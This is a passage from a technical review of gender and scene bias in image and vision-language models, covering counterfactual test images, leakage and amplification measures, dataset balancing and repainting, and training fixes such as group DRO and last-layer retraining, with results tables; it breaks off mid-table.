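The weight α sets how much instability counts. With Δ written as a fraction, the first model ranks higher only if α is greater than 2, and the team gives no rule for choosing α. Publishing the gap before and after each edit would give readers the same information without the unstable percentage or the arbitrary weight.

### Keeping the scene and changing the person

Counterfactual images address the problem more directly by showing a different person in the same scene. If the edit leaves the scene unchanged, the scene cannot cause a difference in the model's answers.

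Smith and colleagues made pairs of images from 3,973 COCO photographs. They cropped out the person, used an image editor to make one feminine and one masculine version, and put each back into the original scene. CLIP's MaxSkew over 25 results was 0.26 on ordinary photographs with balanced genders, which corresponds to one gender holding about 65% of the results. On the edited pairs it was 0.23, which corresponds to about 63%.

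Differences between models shrank more. Five CLIP-style models scored between 0.22 and 0.28 on the balanced photographs and between 0.22 and 0.24 on the pairs. Smith and colleagues conclude that scenes may cause a significant part of the bias reported on ordinary photographs. The paired design may also have narrowed the range by itself, because a query that matches a scene tends to return both versions of it.

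For *SocialCounterfactuals* (2023), Howard, Madasu and colleagues generated whole sets of images instead of editing photographs. Their captions combined 260 occupations with race, gender and physical characteristics. Changing a few words in a caption can make an image generator draw a completely different room. To limit this, they had the generator reuse, for part of the process, its record of which words affected which areas of the picture. They generated 100 candidates for each caption and kept 170,832 images after filtering. In a sample of the sets varying race and gender, 97.5% of the images matched their captions.

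A test of gender alone would miss racial differences in the models' results. When Howard and colleagues searched these sets for "doctor", four of the six models returned mostly men. OpenCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on public data, favoured Asian men, while three others favoured Indian men. CLIP returned slightly more women than men, but no Black women. Across occupations, CLIP's gender skew was nearly twice as large for images of Indian people as for images of Latino people.

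The size of the overall skew is harder to judge, because there are 12 combinations of race and gender and the team scored only the top 12 images for each occupation. A random draw would usually include some groups two or three times and miss others, giving an average MaxSkew of about 1.03. On the occupations held back for testing, CLIP averaged 1.02, FLAVA 0.98 and ALIP 1.40. Random choice is not a perfect baseline, because each set contains every group once, and a model that ranked pictures only by scene would tend to return whole sets and score lower. Even so, only ALIP's average is clearly above what chance could produce.

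Other researchers have used matched pictures to study what models write. Howard and Fraser (2024), in *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models with Counterfactuals*, found that a pictured worker's race, gender and physical characteristics could significantly change how toxic a description was and how many words about competence it contained. *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (2024) reports that most outputs were harmless but a few were highly offensive.

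The results for race also depend on the question. Fraser and Kiritchenko found small and mixed differences when they asked about education or who was the boss, and none when they asked whether an ambiguous scene showed a crime. In the newer photographs that Chen and colleagues made by changing only the face, models rarely chose a Black woman as the higher earner. When GPT-5 compared two versions of a photograph, it tended to pick the man as better educated, but when it rated one picture at a time, it rated women as more educated. Both tests used the same scenes, so measured bias can vary with the task even when the background is controlled.

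### Correlations that image generators add

A counterfactual pair of images isolates gender only if nothing else changes with it. Smith and colleagues warn that an image editor may add pink clothes when prompted to make someone "more feminine", or a beard when prompted to make someone "more masculine". If the editor also gives every male doctor a tie, the test measures the effect of ties as well as gender.

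Image generators also have biases about who does a job. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* found that generators drew men in 68.3% of pictures for professions with no strong gender stereotype. Naming the gender in the prompt controls how many men and women appear, but the generator can still dress or pose them differently.

Filtering can add further bias. Howard and colleagues used CLIP to discard sets of pictures in which it could not recognise enough of the intended races, genders or physical characteristics. This probably removed people with less stereotypical appearances. The team then tested CLIP and similar models on the remaining pictures.

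Scenes with two people are even harder. *VIGNETTE* (2025) first tried to generate them directly, but the results were unreliable. It instead joined separate pictures side by side and blurred the boundary, which leaves each person in their own setting.

Changing only the face in a real photograph avoids some of these problems. Chen and colleagues checked their edited faces and found that 97.9% showed the intended race and gender, but acknowledge that an edit can also alter the person's apparent age, expression, hair or collar.

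Clothing should be tested separately. For *StylisticBias*, Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026) made about 50 variations of each of 500 generated faces, changing one feature at a time, and asked six models for judgements such as "wealthy or poor". Clothing style shifted the judgements most, while the average differences between men and women were small. However, the clothing pictures showed the whole body, while the originals showed only the head and shoulders on a white background, so part of the clothing effect may come from the framing.

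### When weak spatial reasoning looks like bias

A gap can also appear because a model cannot do the task. *VisoGender*, built by Hall, Abrantes and colleagues, tests how models choose pronouns for workers in photographs. Some photographs show only the worker, and the model chooses between captions such as "the doctor and his stethoscope" and "the doctor and her stethoscope". Others also show a second person, such as a patient, and the model must choose the doctor's pronoun. If the two people appear to have different genders, the model must also identify which one is the doctor.

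The table gives accuracy, followed by the gap (accuracy for men minus accuracy for women), both in percentage points. BLIP-2 and GIT are captioning models.

| Model | One person | Two people, same gender | Two people, different genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 92, −14 | 79, −18 | 36, −35 |
| OpenCLIP | 96, −7 | 77, −42 | 44, −32 |
| BLIP-2 | 92, −9 | 93, +6 | 60, +9 |
| GIT | 96, −7 | 97, −7 | 48, −47 |

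When an image showed two people of different genders, most models did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Suppose a model cannot tell the doctor from the patient and always answers "her". It will be right for every female doctor and wrong for every male one. Its accuracy will be 50% and its gap −100 points, the largest possible, even though it does not associate gender with medicine.

In *Improving Bias Metrics in Vision-Language Models by Addressing Inherent Model Disabilities*, Darur, Gouravarapu and colleagues (2024) looked for this problem in the different-gender pictures. They first gave CLIP single words and checked which person's patches matched best. "Woman" matched the woman in 94% of the pictures. Job words matched the worker in 77% of the pictures with a male worker and 63% of those with a female worker. So CLIP could often find the woman or the doctor separately, but it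 failed when a caption combined the two.

They then told the models where the worker was by adding "on the left" or "on the right" to the caption, or by drawing a red circle around the worker. The results again list accuracy first, then the gap.

| Model | No help | Position in caption | Red circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 38, −37 | 48, −20 | 58, −33 |
| OpenCLIP (400 million training images) | 31, −18 | 46, −29 | 41, −24 |
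| BLIP-2 | 61, −28 | 56, +28 | – |
| PaliGemma | 44, +1 | 36, −26 | – |

CLIP's gap shrank with both kinds of help, and Darur and colleagues conclude that the original test probably overestimated CLIP's bias. But OpenCLIP's gap grew, and BLIP-2's changed direction. Most accuracies stayed near or below 50% even with help, so the models still struggled with the task. These results show that the gap is unreliable when a model cannot do the task, but not what the gap would be if it could.

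The one-person pictures are a fairer test because the models choose the right pronoun most of the time. But these pictures are still ordinary photographs of different people in different places, so the background could contribute to the remaining gap.

*VisoGender* also includes a search test, in which most of the CLIP-style models returned more men than women for gender-neutral captions. CLIP itself chose pronouns more accurately for women than for men but ranked men higher in searches, so neither result alone shows its overall gender bias.

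### Crossing people with scenes

Counterfactual sets change the person and keep the scene, while background swaps change the scene and keep the person. To separate the influence of the person from that of the scene, a test must show every person in every scene. The smallest version has two people and two scenes. For example, a researcher could paste a man and a woman, in identical overalls and the same pose, into a garage and a kitchen, and record the probability a model gives to "mechanic" for each image.

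| | Garage (%) | Kitchen (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| Woman | 50 | 6 | 28 |
| Average | 65 | 13 | |

Three subtractions separate the effects:

- **Person:** 50 − 28 = 22 points in favour of the man, averaged over both scenes.
- **Scene:** 65 − 13 = 52 points in favour of the garage, averaged over both people.
- **Combination:** (80 − 20) − (50 − 6) = 16 points. Moving from the kitchen to the garage raises the man's score by 16 points more than the woman's.

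An ordinary image collection would mix these effects. If 80% of the men's pictures and 20% of the women's showed garages, the average scores would be 68% for men and about 15% for women. The gap in the usual test would be 53 points, more than twice the person effect.

The combination effect depends on whether results are measured in percentages or odds. Moving to the garage multiplies the odds of "mechanic" by about 16 for both people (from 1:4 to 4:1 for the man), so the garage has the same effect on both when measured in odds. The researcher should choose the scale before seeing the results. Percentages suit a question about how often users will see a wrong label, while odds suit a question about how strongly the scene influences the model.

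A proper test for gender bias would need many men and women, because two people differ in more than gender. It would also need several photographs of each kind of place, which Barlas and colleagues' audit lacked. Everyone should appear at the same size and in the same position, and every picture should be made by pasting a person onto a background, so that pasting affects all the pictures equally.

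The same design can include race by adding people from each racial group, or clothing by repeating every combination in a second outfit. Cherep and colleagues could have separated the effect of the suit from that of the room in their hiring test by showing each candidate in a suit and in casual clothes, both in an office and at home.

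## Trials of balanced and edited training photographs

The boardroom example showed that a collection with equal numbers of men and women can still link boardrooms to men. A stricter remedy is to balance every job label, so that women make up half of the managers and half of the assistants. The job then gives no information about gender, but the room still can. Suppose a training set has 400 photographs:

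| Job label | People | In a boardroom | At a reception desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 100 men | 90 | 10 |
| Manager | 100 women | 50 | 50 |
| Assistant | 100 men | 50 | 50 |
| Assistant | 100 women | 10 | 90 |

The boardroom photographs show 140 managers and 60 assistants, so a model that uses only the room will label people in boardrooms as managers and people at reception desks as assistants. On new photographs with the same mix, it will label 70% of the men but only 30% of the women as managers, although half of each group are managers.

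### Leakage

In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) introduced a measure called leakage, which can detect this failure even if nobody has labelled the rooms. They train a second classifier, called an attacker, to predict a person's gender from a list of labels without seeing the photograph. Leakage is the share of people whose gender the attacker predicts correctly. The attacker's data has equal numbers of men and women, so random guessing would score 50%.

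Dataset leakage uses the correct labels, and model leakage uses a model's predictions. In the example above, dataset leakage is 50%. Model leakage is 70%, because the attacker can predict "man" whenever the model predicts "manager".

Models make mistakes, and random mistakes make labels less informative about gender. To allow for this, Wang and colleagues added random errors to the correct labels until they were only as accurate as the model's predictions:

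amplification = model leakage − leakage from correct labels with random errors added

Researchers trained ResNet-50 models to recognise objects in COCO and activities in imSitu, but not to predict gender. They then discarded photographs until each label appeared about equally often with men and women, and trained new models on the rest.

| | COCO, original | COCO, balanced | imSitu, original | imSitu, balanced |
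|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training photographs | 22,826 | 6,156 | 24,301 | 14,684 |
| Dataset leakage (%) | 67.7 | 53.2 | 68.3 | 54.0 |
| Leakage with random errors added (%) | 60.5 | 52.9 | 56.5 | 53.2 |
| Model leakage (%) | 70.5 | 63.2 | 76.9 | 74.8 |
| **Amplification (points)** | **9.9** | **10.4** | **20.5** | **21.6** |
| Average precision (%) | 58.2 | 48.2 | 41.0 | 34.6 |

Balancing removed most of the gender information from the labels. Model leakage fell by only seven points on COCO and two on imSitu, so amplification stayed about the same. The models also became less accurate because they had fewer photographs to learn from.

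Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining leakage to unlabelled features. Suppose a collection of photographs shows equal numbers of men and women cooking, and children often appear in the cooking photographs. A model may learn to treat children as a sign of cooking. If children appear more often with women across the whole collection, the model will predict cooking too often for women. An unlabelled reception desk could have the same effect, and COCO's 80 object labels do not cover rooms.

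The experiment did not identify which features the models used, and some may have been on the person. The size of the amplification is also uncertain, because the attacker received the correct labels as yes-or-no values but the model's predictions as raw scores, which contain more detail. That difference may account for part of the ten-point gap on COCO.

### Why labelling more things does not solve the problem

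A developer could also label and balance rooms, children and other features. But *Men Also Do Laundry* (Zhao, Andrews and Xiang, 2022) shows that balancing each feature separately can leave combinations skewed. In imSitu, men are the majority of people unloading things and of people indoors, but women are the majority of people unloading things indoors, where the photographs often show laundry or dishes.

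To test whether models learn such combinations, the team added white pixels to the corners of images of handwritten digits. Each corner pixel appeared equally often with two groups of digits, but some pairs of pixels appeared with one group 80% of the time. In the models' predictions, that share rose to 92% for one such pair and 99% for another. The usual measures, which are calculated for one feature at a time, showed no amplification.

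With n features there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible combinations, so three features give seven, and the 52 COCO objects in the study give about 4.5 quadrillion. Most of these never occur in a photograph, but there are 22,100 possible sets of three objects alone, more than the 18,177 photographs in one of the team's training sets. Many combinations that do occur will have too few men or women to balance. Zhao and colleagues conclude that balancing every combination is probably infeasible.

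They also found that correcting single features can make combinations worse. A resampling method called data repair raised their measure of amplification across combinations from 14.5 to 17.2 on COCO, but lowered it from 37.5 to 16.2 on imSitu. The COCO increase is weak evidence of harm because the measure averages the absolute size of each change, so random errors add up instead of cancelling, and it includes combinations that occur only a few times. Data repair also left the model with fewer training photographs.

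### Balancing the data for CLIP

In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested balancing on much larger collections and trained more than 150 models. They selected images and captions so that perceived gender no longer correlated with occupation, which removed about 10% of the data.

A second version also balanced proxies such as "computer" and "briefcase". In the team's example of why this might help, a model may link pilots to men even if half of the pilots in the data are women, because cockpits look like machines and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data.

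Balancing gender against occupation reduced the models' gender bias about occupations. Adding the proxies made the models less likely to favour "man" over "woman" for unrelated pictures, but the occupation results were worse than when only occupations were balanced. The team suggests this happened because no selection of the data could satisfy all the requirements at once.

They also trained SigLIP on 10 billion examples, with and without balancing that included the proxies. They gave each model one picture of a man and one of a woman and asked which person had a given job, such as nurse. On MIAP, the set of OpenImages photographs with gender labels, the gap between the genders for the most skewed occupation fell from 28.4 points (roughly a 64–36 split) to 20.5 points (roughly 60–40). Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77.0% to 77.5%.

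The gap also fell from 38.8 to 29.9 points on FairFace, a collection of face pictures. These pictures show little background, so balancing seems to have weakened links between jobs and people's appearance. The trial did not measure how balancing affected reliance on rooms.

Using balanced data in the last 10% of training was enough to change a model's general preference for "man" or "woman", but its bias about occupations depended on how much of the training used balanced data. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues therefore recommend balancing the data from the start. They conclude that balancing helps but is not enough by itself.

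### Repainting the person

Another way to balance the scenes is to make two versions of each photograph, one with a man and one with a woman. Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024) did this with COCO photographs in *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*. They masked the person and used an image generator to fill the gap with a man or a woman, leaving the rest of the photograph unchanged. Every kitchen and sports field, along with any features in it that nobody had labelled, then appeared equally often with each gender.

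The generator could still add gendered clothes or objects, so the team made 30 versions for each gender and kept the one that best matched the caption and the original photograph's objects and colours. They trained models on the results and tested them on real photographs. The table gives the results for ResNet-50. Excess leakage is model leakage minus dataset leakage. For the last column, the team hid the people in the test photographs, counted how often the model predicted each gender, and divided the larger count by the smaller.

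| Training photographs | Average precision (%) | Excess leakage | Gender ratio with people hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.4 | 13.4 | 6.3 |
| Some photographs repeated to balance labels | 62.6 | 9.7 | 3.8 |
| Some photographs removed to balance labels | 58.3 | 12.2 | 2.0 |
| Original plus repainted | 66.9 | 8.1 | 4.6 |
| Repainted only | 66.0 | 7.5 | 1.1 |

Training only on repainted photographs cut excess leakage by almost half and lowered precision by 0.4 points. The team tested skin tone separately from gender and reports similar conclusions.

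The improvement in the gender ratio is harder to interpret. The original photographs showed more men than women, while the repainted set had equal numbers, so a model trained on the repainted set would be less likely to answer "man" when no person was visible. A ratio near 1 can also hide opposite stereotypes that cancel out, such as "woman" for kitchens and "man" for sports fields.

The selection step also did not remove every change to the pictures. Human judges rated the objects held by or near the person as similar to the original in 57% of the selected images, up from 9% without selection, so some repainted men and women still had different objects with them.

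Mixing real and repainted photographs created a new shortcut. The original collection had more men, so most of the repainted people in the mixed set were women, and a model could treat traces of repainting as a sign of a woman. To test for this, the team repainted a random body part in each test photograph. For the ResNet-50 trained on the mixture, the ratio of "man" to "woman" predictions fell from 3.7 to 1.5, although the proportion of men in the photographs did not change. For the model trained only on repainted people, the ratio fell only from 1.9 to 1.8.

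### Hiding gender in the pixels

Some researchers have tried to remove signs of gender from training photographs instead of balancing them. Wang and colleagues compared several ways of doing this. The simplest was to black out or blur the people. They also trained a network to produce a mask for each photograph, rewarding it for keeping the picture intact and the objects or activity recognisable, and for making a gender classifier fail.

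| What the edit hides | COCO: amplification | COCO: precision (%) | imSitu: amplification | imSitu: precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.9 | 58.2 | 20.5 | 41.0 |
| Faces | 9.3 | 55.9 | 19.8 | 38.2 |
| People, by blurring | 8.2 | 55.1 | – | – |
| People, by blacking out their silhouettes | 6.0 | 53.8 | – | – |
| People, by blacking out a box around them | 5.3 | 47.4 | 10.1 | 21.8 |
| Whatever the learned mask selects | 8.0 | 56.1 | 15.5 | 36.9 |

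Hiding faces made little difference. Covering the whole person with a box reduced amplification by about half, but it also nearly halved precision on imSitu, where the person's pose and tools often identify the activity. Even when boxes covered the people in COCO images, the attacker correctly guessed their gender from the model's predictions 64.0% of the time. The model's predictions must have relied on the surroundings or on the box itself.

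In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister and colleagues trained the same kind of mask on COCO and checked which pixels it removed. Of those pixels, 76.8% were in the background and 23.2% were on people. On average, the mask hid about a fifth of the background.

Background made up 76.8% of the pixels the mask removed, but it also makes up most of a photograph, so this share does not show that the mask removed background disproportionately. By the team's count, people take up about 13% to 18% of a COCO image, so random removal would take more than 80% of its pixels from the background. This suggests that the mask removed people's pixels at a somewhat higher rate, though the comparison is rough because some photographs show several people.

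Meister and colleagues conclude that nobody can remove gender from a collection without also removing information that the task needs, such as objects and scenery. One reply is that a method only needs to weaken the links that cause harm. This is compatible with their recommendations, in which they say that differences between pictures of men and women are not always harmful and that practitioners should decide which ones to allow.

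The learned mask's results support part of that reply. The mask lowered amplification by 1.9 points on COCO and 5.0 on imSitu, while precision fell by 2.1 and 4.1 points, so partial removal is possible with a moderate loss of precision. But its training did not distinguish harmful links from useful ones. If operating theatres predicted "man" in a set of workplace photographs, training would push the mask toward hiding the theatre, along with its evidence about the job.

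### Random backgrounds

The most direct way to make a scene uninformative is to paste each person or object onto a random background. The best-controlled results for this method are for objects. Xiao and colleagues trained copies of ResNet-50 on different versions of their nine-class ImageNet set and tested each copy on several versions.

| Training photographs | Accuracy on ordinary photographs (%) | On pasted, matching backgrounds (%) | On pasted, random backgrounds (%) |
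|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.0 | 73.8 | 53.6 |
| Pasted onto matching backgrounds | 75.0 | 74.4 | 51.4 |
| Pasted onto random backgrounds | 73.2 | 71.3 | 71.5 |

Training on images with random backgrounds raised accuracy on such images by 18 points and eliminated the background gap. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by almost 13 points, which looks like a serious drawback.

The middle row suggests that pasting caused most of that loss. The copy trained on matching backgrounds could still use the scene, but it also lost 11 points on ordinary photographs. Randomising the backgrounds increased the loss by only about two points. Better cut-outs, or a mixture of ordinary and pasted photographs, might therefore keep much of the benefit with a smaller loss.

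Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025) tried such a mixture on videos of people in *Seeing Beyond the Scene*. Their models had to name the action in each video, and some of the actions resemble jobs. When they pasted people doing other things onto backgrounds from weather forecasts, CLIP still labelled 89% of the videos "presenting weather forecast".

To reduce reliance on background scenes, researchers cut the people out of 24,668 training videos, pasted them onto unrelated scenes and added the edited videos to the originals. They also tried removing the background. The tests included people pasted onto the wrong scene and people miming actions without the usual setting.

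| Result (%) | Ordinary training | Random scenes added | Background removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on ordinary videos | 49.9 | 46.6 | 23.5 |
| Correct when the scene is wrong | 9.6 | 14.7 | 23.3 |
| Names the scene's action instead | 23.4 | 14.4 | 2.1 |
| Correct on mimed actions | 6.9 | 10.2 | 9.5 |

Adding random scenes lowered accuracy by 3.4 points on ordinary videos and raised it by 5.1 points on videos where the scene didn't match the action. The model still predicted the action suggested by the scene almost as often as the one the person was performing. Removing the background nearly eliminated that error but halved accuracy on ordinary videos.

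The wrong-scene test also used pasted people, so the model may have improved partly because it had become used to pasting. The mimed videos contained no pasting, so the gain there suggests that the model learned more about the person. But the added videos doubled the training set, and the trial had no comparison with people pasted onto matching scenes.

The loss of accuracy on ordinary videos also depended on the model. One design, which processed the full video and a cut-out of the person separately, lost 12.4 points when the team added the random scenes, while its accuracy on wrong scenes rose from 12.8% to 24.3%.

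Zhou and colleagues did not report results by gender, so it remains unknown whether weakening the scene's influence made gender more influential.

### Generated training photographs

Image generators can produce the combinations that a collection lacks, such as women in garages, without cutting and pasting. But a generator may have learned the same correlations. Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found in *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* that Stable Diffusion often generated water when they asked for a water bird on land.

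The researchers tried to improve the results by training versions of the generator on the real photographs in each group. They generated 5,000 images per group, kept the 75% with the highest CLIP scores, and trained a classifier on equal numbers from each group. Finally, they retrained only the classifier's last layer on real photographs, because retraining the whole classifier on skewed data could bring the bias back.

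On Waterbirds and two collections of faces, this approach worked about as well as established correction methods, and it did better when 99.9% of the training photographs followed the misleading pattern. Such a set has too few exceptions to learn from, so the team used a generator trained on blond women, for example, to make pictures of blond men. The face collections tested hair colour, age and gender, so the results for people do not cover workplaces or other scenes.

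Generated pictures may also help after training, when users put a few captioned photographs in a prompt to show a vision-language model how to write captions. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* reports that replacing those photographs with pictures generated from the same captions reduced gender bias in the captions that named a gender, with little change in overall caption quality. Most of the models also named gender less often, so the captions that still did may have described people whose gender was easier to judge. This could account for some of the improvement.

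## Trials of altered training objectives and model corrections

Balancing photographs, replacing backgrounds and hiding pixels change the training data. Developers can instead keep the data and change the training objective, the quantity that training is designed to minimise, or correct the model after training. The best-measured gains are in classifying birds and celebrities' hair colour. Most of these methods need labels for the cue that the developer wants the model to ignore.

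### Unsure when the person is hidden

Hendricks, Burns and colleagues (2018), in *Women Also Snowboard*, wanted a captioning model to choose between "man" and "woman" from the person's appearance instead of from a kitchen or a snowboard. They took COCO photographs and made a second copy of each, filling the person's silhouette with the picture's average colour. They then added two penalties to the usual one for a wrong caption:

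- **Confusion**, on the copy with the person hidden: |P("woman") − P("man")|
- **Confidence**, on the original photograph: P(wrong gender word) ÷ P(right gender word)

Suppose a photograph shows a woman, and the model gives "woman" a probability of 0.5, "man" 0.2 and "person" 0.3. The confidence penalty is 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. If the probabilities for "woman" and "man" were swapped, it would be 2.5. Neither calculation includes "person", so the model can still choose a neutral word. The method needs an outline of each person and captions that mention gender.

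The ordinary test set had about three men for every woman, and a second test set had equal numbers. A neutral word did not count as an error.

| Training | Error, ordinary test (%) | Error, balanced test (%) | Women called men (%) | Men called women (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.8 | 19.3 | 34.1 | 4.2 |
| Women's photographs repeated to match men's | 12.9 | 18.3 | 33.8 | 4.4 |
| Confusion penalty only | 12.4 | 17.4 | 30.4 | 5.1 |
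| Confidence penalty only | 7.6 | 10.1 | 16.0 | 4.2 |
| Both penalties | 7.0 | 8.1 | 13.0 | 4.6 |

The corrected model used neutral words such as "person" more often, for 30% of women, up from 20%, and for 36% of men, up from 21%. A model that always used neutral words would make no gender errors, but this change accounts for only part of the improvement. Among captions of women that named a gender, the share that named the wrong one fell from 42% to 18%. For men, it rose from 5% to 7%. Overall caption quality fell slightly, from 25.2 to 24.3 on METEOR, a standard score for similarity to human captions.

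Most of the improvement came from the confidence penalty, which does not use the hidden-person copies. The confusion penalty alone lowered the error rate on the ordinary test by only half a point.

The hidden-person copies also still contain gender cues because, as in the earlier masking tests on COCO, a filled-in silhouette shows hair length and posture. The confusion penalty therefore discourages the model from using these cues as well as the kitchen, even though they are real evidence about the person. Flat, person-shaped patches of colour are also rare in ordinary photographs, so a model could learn to give uncertain predictions only when it detects one, and keep using the kitchen the rest of the time.

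Hendricks and colleagues used heatmaps to check which parts of an image the models relied on for the words "man" and "woman". The strongest point fell on the person in 37.0% of images with standard training, compared with 21.0% for a random point. In the corrected model, trained with both penalties, the figure rose to 47.5%, but the strongest evidence still lay elsewhere in about half of the images. Some links between objects and gender also remained. Among captions that mentioned a person with a motorcycle, a male word appeared in 40% of those written by humans, 81% of those from the standard model and 65% of those from the corrected model.

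### Keeping the context available

In *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) tried to make a network rely less on context without discarding context entirely, because it is often useful. In their example, skis appear with a person in 2,209 images of a labelled version of COCO and without one in only 29, so a network trained on these images may fail to recognise skis on their own.

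Their first method uses heatmaps of the regions that raise the score for each label. During training, it penalises overlap between the heatmaps for "skis" and "person". A second penalty keeps both heatmaps close to those of an ordinary network, so that they stay on the objects.

The second method divides the network's final features at random into two halves:

1. When skis appear with a person, the network learns from both halves.
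2. When skis appear alone, the method replaces the second half with its recent average, so the network has to learn from the first half.
3. The rare images of skis alone count for more. Their weight is the square root of the ratio between the two kinds of image, √(2,209 ÷ 29), or about 8.7.
4. On new photographs, the network uses both halves.

The table gives average precision for the 20 categories that depended most on their context.

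| Training | Object without its usual context (%) | Object with its usual context (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24.5 | 66.2 |
| Rare images given ten times the weight | 30.4 | 60.8 |
| Heatmaps kept apart | 26.4 | 64.9 |
| Features divided | 28.8 | 66.0 |

Dividing the features improved results by 4.3 points where the usual context was missing, with almost no loss where it was present. Extra weight alone brought a larger improvement where the context was missing but lowered results by 5.4 points where it was present. Even with the divided features, precision was 37 points lower without the usual context than with it.

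Both methods need only labels for what is in each image, not outlines or boxes. To use them for jobs, a developer would also have to label the rooms and would need some photographs of each job outside its usual room. The heatmap method would be a poor fit because a room doesn't occupy a separate region of the image, as a pair of skis does. In several of the pairs, the "context" was the person, so the trial partly measured how well a network recognises sports equipment when nobody is in the image.

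### Training for the worst-off group

Standard training minimises the average loss over all photographs, where the loss is a number that grows as the model's answers get worse. Rare combinations, such as a surgeon in an office, barely affect this average. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, instead minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over θ: max over g of [average loss of model θ on group g]

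Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, and each group g is one combination of label and cue, such as surgeons in offices. The table compares two hypothetical models on 1,000 photographs.

| Group | Photographs | Model A: accuracy (%) | Model B: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeons in operating theatres | 450 | 98 | 91 |
| Surgeons in offices | 50 | 40 | 80 |
| Cleaners in offices | 450 | 98 | 91 |
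| Cleaners in operating theatres | 50 | 45 | 82 |
| **Average** | | **92** | **90** |
| **Worst group** | | **40** | **80** |

If the loss is the error rate, model A is better under the standard training objective because its average error is 8%, compared with 10% for model B. Model B is better under the group DRO objective because its worst group has an error of 20%, compared with 60% for model A's.

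Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed a practical way to train on this objective. Their algorithm keeps a weight for each group. Each update multiplies a group's weight by e^(step size × loss), then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If all four groups start with equal weights and the step size is 1, one update with model A's error rates as the losses gives weights of 0.18, 0.33, 0.18 and 0.31. Standard training would weight the same groups by size, at 0.45, 0.05, 0.45 and 0.05.

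Group DRO alone did not always help, because a large network can memorise its training photographs. The team trained a ResNet-50 to recognise blond hair in CelebA, where only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show blond men. With either standard training or group DRO, the network classified nearly every training photograph correctly, so group DRO had no poorly classified group to improve. Worst-group accuracy on new photographs was 41.1% with both methods. When the team added a strong penalty on large weights, which prevents memorisation, worst-group accuracy was 86.7% with group DRO and 37.8% with standard training.

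Small groups are the easiest to memorise, so the team tried adding C ÷ √n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant chosen by testing. In the surgeon example, a group of 50 would have three times as much added to its loss as a group of 450. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

With all settings tuned, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 91.4% on Waterbirds and from 47.8% to 88.9% on CelebA. Average accuracy fell by 3.5 and 2.0 points, respectively. A simpler method, which shows the network each group equally often, reached worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, so most of the gain came from giving the rare groups more weight.

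Group DRO needs a group label for every training photograph, and it protects only the labeled groups. In model B, the 80% accuracy for surgeons in offices could combine 95% accuracy for 40 men with 20% for 10 women. Adding gender to the labels would expose this failure, but it would also double the number of groups to eight and leave fewer photographs in each.

### Retraining only the last layer

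A network's last layer turns its features into a score for each label. A network might therefore detect a surgeon's clothes and still assign the label "cleaner", because its last layer gives too much weight to the office background.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found this pattern in Waterbirds. A ResNet-50 with standard training had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on birds in scenes and 93.7% on the same kinds of bird against plain grey. Another, which had never seen a bird on the wrong background in training, scored 38.4% in scenes and 94% on grey. Both networks had learned to recognise the birds, but the background overrode that evidence in the scenes.

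Their correction has three steps:

1. Train the network in the standard way on all the photographs.
2. Discard the last layer, and record the remaining network's features for a small set of photographs with equal numbers from each group.
3. Fit a new last layer to those features.

For the surgeons and cleaners, a developer could use all 50 photographs from each rare group and 50 from each common one. The correction needs group labels only for this small set, and fitting the new layer takes minutes.

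Retraining the last layer can work only if the earlier layers have kept the right information. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with stacked pictures, in which a simple digit at the top predicted whether the bottom showed a car or a truck. They could recover the car-or-truck information well when the digit was sometimes misleading, but not reliably when it was right in every training picture. A collection that showed surgeons only in operating theatres might cause the same failure if the surgeons' clothes were hard to make out. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, also found that networks can discard key information before the last layer. They improved worst-group accuracy on several standard tests by fitting the new classifier to features from every layer.

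The gains outside Waterbirds can be much smaller. In the ImageNet trial by Li and colleagues described earlier, retraining the last layer on altered backgrounds reduced the background gap by only about half a point.

### Inferring the groups

Labelling every scene is expensive, and annotators cannot label cues they have not noticed, so some methods try to find the groups automatically. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains one model, collects the training photographs it misclassifies, and gives them extra weight when training a second model.

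If the first model made errors at model A's rates, it would misclassify about 76 of the 1,000 photographs. About three-quarters of those errors (58) would come from the tenth of the photographs that show people in unusual scenes. Most of the extra weight would therefore go to these photographs, without anyone having to label the scenes. Some would also go to blurred or wrongly labelled photographs, which the first model gets wrong for other reasons.

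Kirichenko and colleagues compared last-layer retraining with group DRO and three methods that infer groups: JTT, Correct-n-Contrast and Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA). Correct-n-Contrast finds likely exceptions much as JTT does, then trains the network to give photographs with the same label similar features. SSA learns from a small set of photographs with group labels how to label the rest. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy.

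| Method | Where it uses group labels | Waterbirds (%) | CelebA hair colour (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Nowhere | 74.9, 98.1 | 46.9, 95.3 |
| JTT | Tuning | 86.7, 93.3 | 81.1, 88.0 |
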